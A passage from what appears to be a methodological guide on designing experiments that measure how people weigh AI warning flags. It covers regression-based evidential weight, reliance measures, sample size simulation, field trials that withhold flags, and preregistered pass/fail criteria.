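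A study of average beliefs would miss this failure, because in this example two errors cancel out. Crowding out makes people too suspicious when the file looks innocent and too trusting when it looks guilty. The harm is easiest to see with an uninformative flag. If the banner lowers the coefficient to 0.5 in that case too, people who see eight round amounts will estimate 69%, compared with 78.5% without the banner and a correct answer of 83.5%.

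The coefficient can fall because people read less of the file or because they discount what they have read. The researcher can distinguish these causes by repeating the regression with only the invoices each person opened. If the coefficient is then the same with and without the banner, it fell in the first regression because people read less. This second comparison is less reliable because people choose when to stop reading. Reading less after a strong flag can be sensible, but an uninformative flag gives no reason to read less.

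In real cases, nobody knows the exact strength of a person's own evidence. A researcher can estimate it from the probability the person gives without the AI, but random error in that answer will make the coefficient look too low. The no-flag group therefore has to go through the same two steps, with a blank page in place of the flag, so the same distortion affects both groups.

### Why slopes are safer than ratios

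A simpler analysis would calculate each person's evidential weight on each case and average the results, but these ratios are unstable for weak flags. A flag from the worst detector should move someone from 50% to 55%. Ordinary rounding could lead them to say 52%, which gives a ratio of 0.4, or 58%, which gives 1.6.

A regression slope avoids dividing each answer by a tiny number. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) explains that, for the weight of advice, the least-squares slope is an average of the ratios from single rounds, each weighted by the square of the distance between the advice and the first estimate. The same holds for evidential weight. Suppose someone moves 0.6 in log-odds when the right change is 0.2, then 1.12 when the right change is 1.4. The ratios are 3.0 and 0.8, which average 1.9. The slope is 0.84, because the second judgment counts 49 times as much as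 the first.

A single slope fitted to all flags would mostly reflect the strong ones, so the researcher should estimate w separately for each detector, as Augenblick and colleagues did for each signal strength in one of their analyses. The correct change for the uninformative detector is zero, so the outcome there is instead half the difference in log-odds between the "flagged" and "not flagged" answers.

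Researchers who use ratios often discard or limit extreme values, which can create an effect where none exists. In its ratio analysis, *Strategic Advice* dropped cases where the advice was less than five units from the first estimate and limited ratios to between zero and one. Suppose someone ignores worthless advice, but their answers vary at random, giving ratios of 0.5 and −0.5 equally often. The average is zero, but changing every negative ratio to zero raises it to 0.25, and the person then seems to be following the advice.

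*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) recommends regressions that estimate individual differences along with the average. If half of the participants in a test of warnings ignore a flag and the other half give it twice its proper weight, the average equals the proper weight, but nobody is using the flag correctly.

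Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and people may often give these answers. In the age-judgment experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 14.1% of first answers were between 96% and 100%. The researcher could treat 0% as 0.5% and 100% as 99.5%, but should choose these limits before seeing the data and check whether other limits change the result.

### What else to record

The researcher should report accuracy on problems the detector flagged separately from accuracy on problems it missed, since a design can improve the first and worsen the second. The researcher should also record the time spent per file, the number of extra invoices opened, and how often people correctly override a wrong verdict. When the AI states probabilities, it is also useful to measure V(x), the accuracy of people who see probability x.

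Researchers can use the same answers to calculate the cost of people's decisions. With the costs in the earlier checking example, the calculation assumes that people check a file only if they report a probability above 5%. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers can apply a new scoring rule to people's beliefs in this way if the original payment rewarded honest answers. But fear of blame can make people check files they believe are clean, so the experiment should also ask for actual decisions on some files.

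If a participant estimates an 80% chance of a problem after a warning, and the problem's base rate is 5%, the estimate alone doesn't show how they reached it. They may have forgotten the base rate, misread the detector's accuracy, combined the two badly or moved the slider carelessly. Researchers can distinguish the first two causes from the others by asking a few questions about the base rate and error rates during the session.

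The test should also run for several sessions, because a striking colour might help on the first day and lose its effect by the third week, or people might learn that a hedged note is worth checking. In the later sessions, participants should see the true answer after each file. Hullman and colleagues note that people learn little from any single outcome, so participants will need to see many cases.

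### Measuring reliance

Many studies measure "appropriate reliance" on AI instead of belief. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 of these studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found no agreed measure. The table shows the main measures, with two from a newer framework in the last row.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | People may agree without using the AI |
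| Switching | First answers that people change after seeing the AI's | Good and bad changes count alike |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the AI's answer when it is right and the first answer was wrong | It requires a first answer |
| Relative self-reliance | First answers that people keep when they are right and the AI is wrong | It requires a first answer |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | The payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and by following it in the wrong cases | The researcher must know the best possible result |

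High agreement with an AI does not necessarily mean good reliance on it. Suppose a person is right about 70% of yes-or-no cases, an AI is right about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 62% of cases even if the person never looks at the AI's answers. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts a case as over-reliance whenever the AI and the person's final answer are both wrong, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's advice.

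The two relative measures avoid this by using only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same distinction and notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the answer and advice match.

These measures can still mislead when most flags are false. With flag A, the strong flag on a rare problem, a reviewer who first assumes that every file is clean and then checks all the flagged ones would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. A reviewer who ignores every flag would get the opposite scores. The scores don't show that the first policy was much cheaper in the earlier example.

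*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses payoffs instead. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. In 50 of them, signs in the case show that the AI is 90% likely to be right, and in the other 50 the AI is only 30% likely to be right. The person does best by following the AI in the first 50 and keeping their own answer in the rest, which gives 80 correct answers on average.

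Someone who follows the AI in a random half of the cases gets 50 right. They follow it as often as they should, but often in the wrong cases, so Guo and colleagues would count the whole loss as discrimination loss. Someone who always follows the AI gets 60 right. Their loss is entirely reliance loss, because nobody who always follows the AI could do better. The first person needs help telling good advice from bad, while the second needs a reason to follow less advice.

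Chat assistants are harder to study because they may give several suggestions over a long conversation instead of one verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how people's reliance changes from one turn to the next, whether they check sources, and whether they achieve their goal, which may have to be measured days or weeks later. For the contract note, it would be useful to record whether the lawyer opened both clauses and whether the signed contract contained a mistake. Recording whether the lawyer agreed with the note would be much less useful, because the note flags only a possible mistake.

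### Misleading instructions, novices and single cases

If researchers misstate an AI's accuracy, sensible behaviour can look like bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, criticises an experiment in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the main task the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions. The researchers interpreted participants' readiness to follow wrong predictions as anchoring bias.

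Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time, and the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. When they disagree with an AI that is 85% accurate, the AI is right about 75% of the time, so they should follow it. If the AI is really only 58% accurate, it is right in 43% of disagreements. Participants who followed it could therefore have been reasoning correctly from a false accuracy figure. Collins also observes that in a second experiment, the versions that led people to follow fewer wrong predictions also led them to follow fewer right ones, and overall performance hardly changed.

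Any accuracy figures in a test of warnings, including those in the wording being tested, must be true of the cases that participants see. For example, if participants read in a note that 30 of 200 similar notes led to corrections, about 15% of the notes in the experiment should be right.

Novices are a poor substitute for the people who will use the system. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. A flag may lead people to neglect what they already know about a case. Novices may know too little for this to matter, so a design could look harmless when tested on them and still make auditors' decisions worse. The supplier task is useful for rejecting bad designs cheaply, but auditors should then try the remaining designs on past invoices whose outcomes are known.

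Researchers also need many cases. The teachers who saw an AI-detection score all marked the same essay, so adding more teachers would not have shown how the score affects marks on other essays. Suppose a warning lowers marks by five points on average, but the effect varies between essays with a standard deviation of ten. A study of one essay could easily find a drop of 15 points or a rise of five. With 40 essays, the standard error from this variation falls from ten points to about 1.6. The analysis must then account for similarities among judgments of the same case and among judgments by the same person, as Kovach and colleagues did for photographs and participants.

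### Choosing the sample size

Testing weak flags requires far more data than testing strong ones. Suppose answers vary at random with a standard deviation of one in log-odds, and the researcher wants a standard error of 0.15 for the flag coefficient. The researcher would need about 23 judgments for a detector that is right 80% of the time and about 1,100 for one that is right 55% of the time.

People also differ in how much weight they give a flag. If those weights have a standard deviation of one, the weak detector requires about 100 people in each group, each judging 20 files with it. Cases differ too, and comparisons between groups are less precise than estimates for one group. Simulation is an easier way to allow for all of this at once:

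1. Write a program that generates participants, files and verdicts, using a pilot study to estimate how much people and cases vary.
2. Generate thousands of experiments of a given size in which the new design works, and analyse each one exactly as planned.
3. Count how many the design passes, and increase the size until that share is high enough, such as 90%.
4. Repeat the process for a design that slightly exceeds the acceptable level of harm, and make sure that it rarely passes.

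Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating an ideal participant to see whether the experiment could detect any benefit from the signal. In the supplier task, with a base rate of 50%, someone who has read the whole file should let a flag from the weakest detector change their verdict only when exactly six of the 12 amounts are round. That happens in about 18% of files, and the flag raises accuracy on them from 50% to 55%, so overall accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points. Detecting that gain from right and wrong answers alone would take more than 30,000 judgments in each group, which is a strong reason to ask participants for probabilities.

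Before collecting data, the researcher should publish the hypotheses, sample size, exclusions, treatment of extreme answers and main regression. This preregistration stops the researcher from choosing among many analyses after seeing the results. Collins criticizes the experiment on students' results on this point, because it tested the effect of extra time with an unusual and unexplained statistical method. Publishing the data as well would let others try different methods.

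### From the laboratory to real work

A field trial can show whether a design still works when people are busy and mistakes have consequences. The safest version gives everyone the warning but randomly varies its presentation, so nobody loses information and the trial directly compares the old and new designs.

To measure the effect of a warning, testers must run the system on every case as usual but hide a random share of its flags. Cases with shown and hidden flags are alike on average, so later differences between them come from showing the flag. Someone who doesn't know which flags were shown must then thoroughly check a random sample of cases from both groups. If only cases with shown flags are checked thoroughly, the problems that people miss in the other group will never appear in the data.

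A trial that hides individual flags can exaggerate the benefit of showing them. Reviewers who are used to seeing flags may take a missing one as a sign that the case is clean, and so do worse than they would with no system. One solution is to turn the system off for randomly chosen teams or weeks and tell the reviewers that it is off. Unlike hiding individual flags, this also shows how flags affect people's attention to cases that the AI would not have flagged. But the trial needs enough teams or weeks that a single busy week could not distort the result.

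The stakes limit which warnings a researcher may withhold. If a researcher hid 20 of the 200 notes in the contract example, lawyers would lose only about 80 minutes overall. But hiding a flag known to prevent serious harm, such as a reliable warning of a dangerous drug dose, would be wrong. Withholding a flag is easiest to justify when there is real doubt about whether it helps and any harm would be small or reversible.

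Even then, an ethics committee should approve the trial, and reviewers should know that some flags will be missing. An independent group should watch the results and be able to stop the trial early. Where possible, the system should hide flags only until the reviewer has made a first decision, then show them before anyone acts on that decision.

The trial should also be large enough to be informative, since otherwise it imposes risks without producing a useful result. Suppose lawyers catch 90% of mistakes with a note and 60% without one. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 32 real mistakes in each group. If 15% of notes are right, the trial would have to hide about 210 notes to get 32 real mistakes in the group without notes.

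### Pass and fail criteria

The researcher has to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable. The limits below are examples for the supplier task. Each applies to the whole 90% confidence interval, not just the central estimate.

| Outcome with the new design | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 55% detector's flag | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | Below 0.5 or above 1.5 |
| Weight of the 80% detector's flag | Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Below 0.8 or above 1.2 |
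| Shift toward an uninformative flag | Less than 0.1 in log-odds | More than 0.1 |
| Fall in the own-evidence coefficient, compared with no flag | Less than 0.1 | More than 0.1 |
| Fall in the share of problems found among those the AI missed | Less than 3 percentage points | More than 3 points |
| Total cost of checks and missed problems | Lower than with the current design | Higher than with the current design |

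The range for the weak flag is wide because errors in its weight barely affect belief. At a base rate of 50%, weights of 0.5 and 1.5 lead to beliefs of 52.5% and 57.5%, when the right answer is 55%. The same range would be too wide for the strong flag, since it would allow any belief from 67% to 89% when the right answer is 80%.

A design passes only if it meets every criterion in the first session and in the last. With enough data, the invented banner would meet the limits for the flag's weight but fail the criterion for own evidence, whose coefficient fell by 0.3. If an interval spans a limit, the result is inconclusive, and the researcher should collect more data under a rule fixed in the preregistration. Finding no statistically significant harm in a small study does not count as a pass.
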